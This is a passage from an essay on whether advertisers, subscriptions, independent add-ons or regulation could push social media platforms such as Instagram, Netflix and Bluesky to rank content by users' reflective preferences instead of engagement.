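An operator funded by advertising has reason to run a cascade only as far as it raises retention. The operator also decides which preferences users can state. In June 2026, Instagram extended its topic controls to the main feed, but users couldn't use them to ask for more posts from accounts they follow, as Bell (2026) notes in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*. Later that month, Instagram was testing easier ways to reach the controls, but they still left out some of users' biggest requests, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*. Instagram will learn much more about which subjects people like than about whether they would rather hear from their friends.

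In September 2025 Meta announced a paid version of Facebook and Instagram without adverts for users in Britain. Subscriptions like this make time spent less important, but they don't automatically change the ranking or its goal. Cunningham quotes a 2015 paper in which Netflix, a subscription service, said that more viewing was strongly correlated with fewer cancellations, so it judged new algorithms partly by viewing time. A subscription service that wants to do better has to measure whether people are glad they subscribed. There may be some demand for this, since Khambatta and colleagues' participants said they would pay 19% more for recommendations based on their ideals, though they didn't have to pay.

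An independent add-on can work for the user without earning anything from adverts. Mozilla's extension shows that outsiders can add a better button to YouTube. But an add-on depends on the platform's permission, and both Forethought and Griffith expect platforms to resist. In July 2023, Hsu and colleagues were limited in how many people they could recruit because Twitter had sharply cut the amount of data outsiders could collect. Some social networks are more open. Bluesky, for example, lets outsiders supply feeds, and *Bonsai*, a 2025 system that makes feeds from users' written goals, was tested there. An add-on for Ruth's app could use her interview to reorder the videos it receives, but she or somebody else would have to pay for the interview.

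Regulation can force a change that no payer wants. In December 2026, Instagram gave American teenagers a way to opt out of its algorithm. *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes this as the first part of Meta's settlement over social media harms. Few teenagers will opt out if they behave like users on Twitter, where between 1% and 10% opted out of the algorithmic feed. Those who do still won't get a feed based on what they would want on reflection.

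A rule about results might do more. The Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests using outside surveys of regret to check whether a platform serves its users' long-term preferences. If regulators required platforms to publish the survey results, those that ranked only by clicks would have to find out how many of their users regret what they watch, while a platform with a cascade would already have a good estimate.
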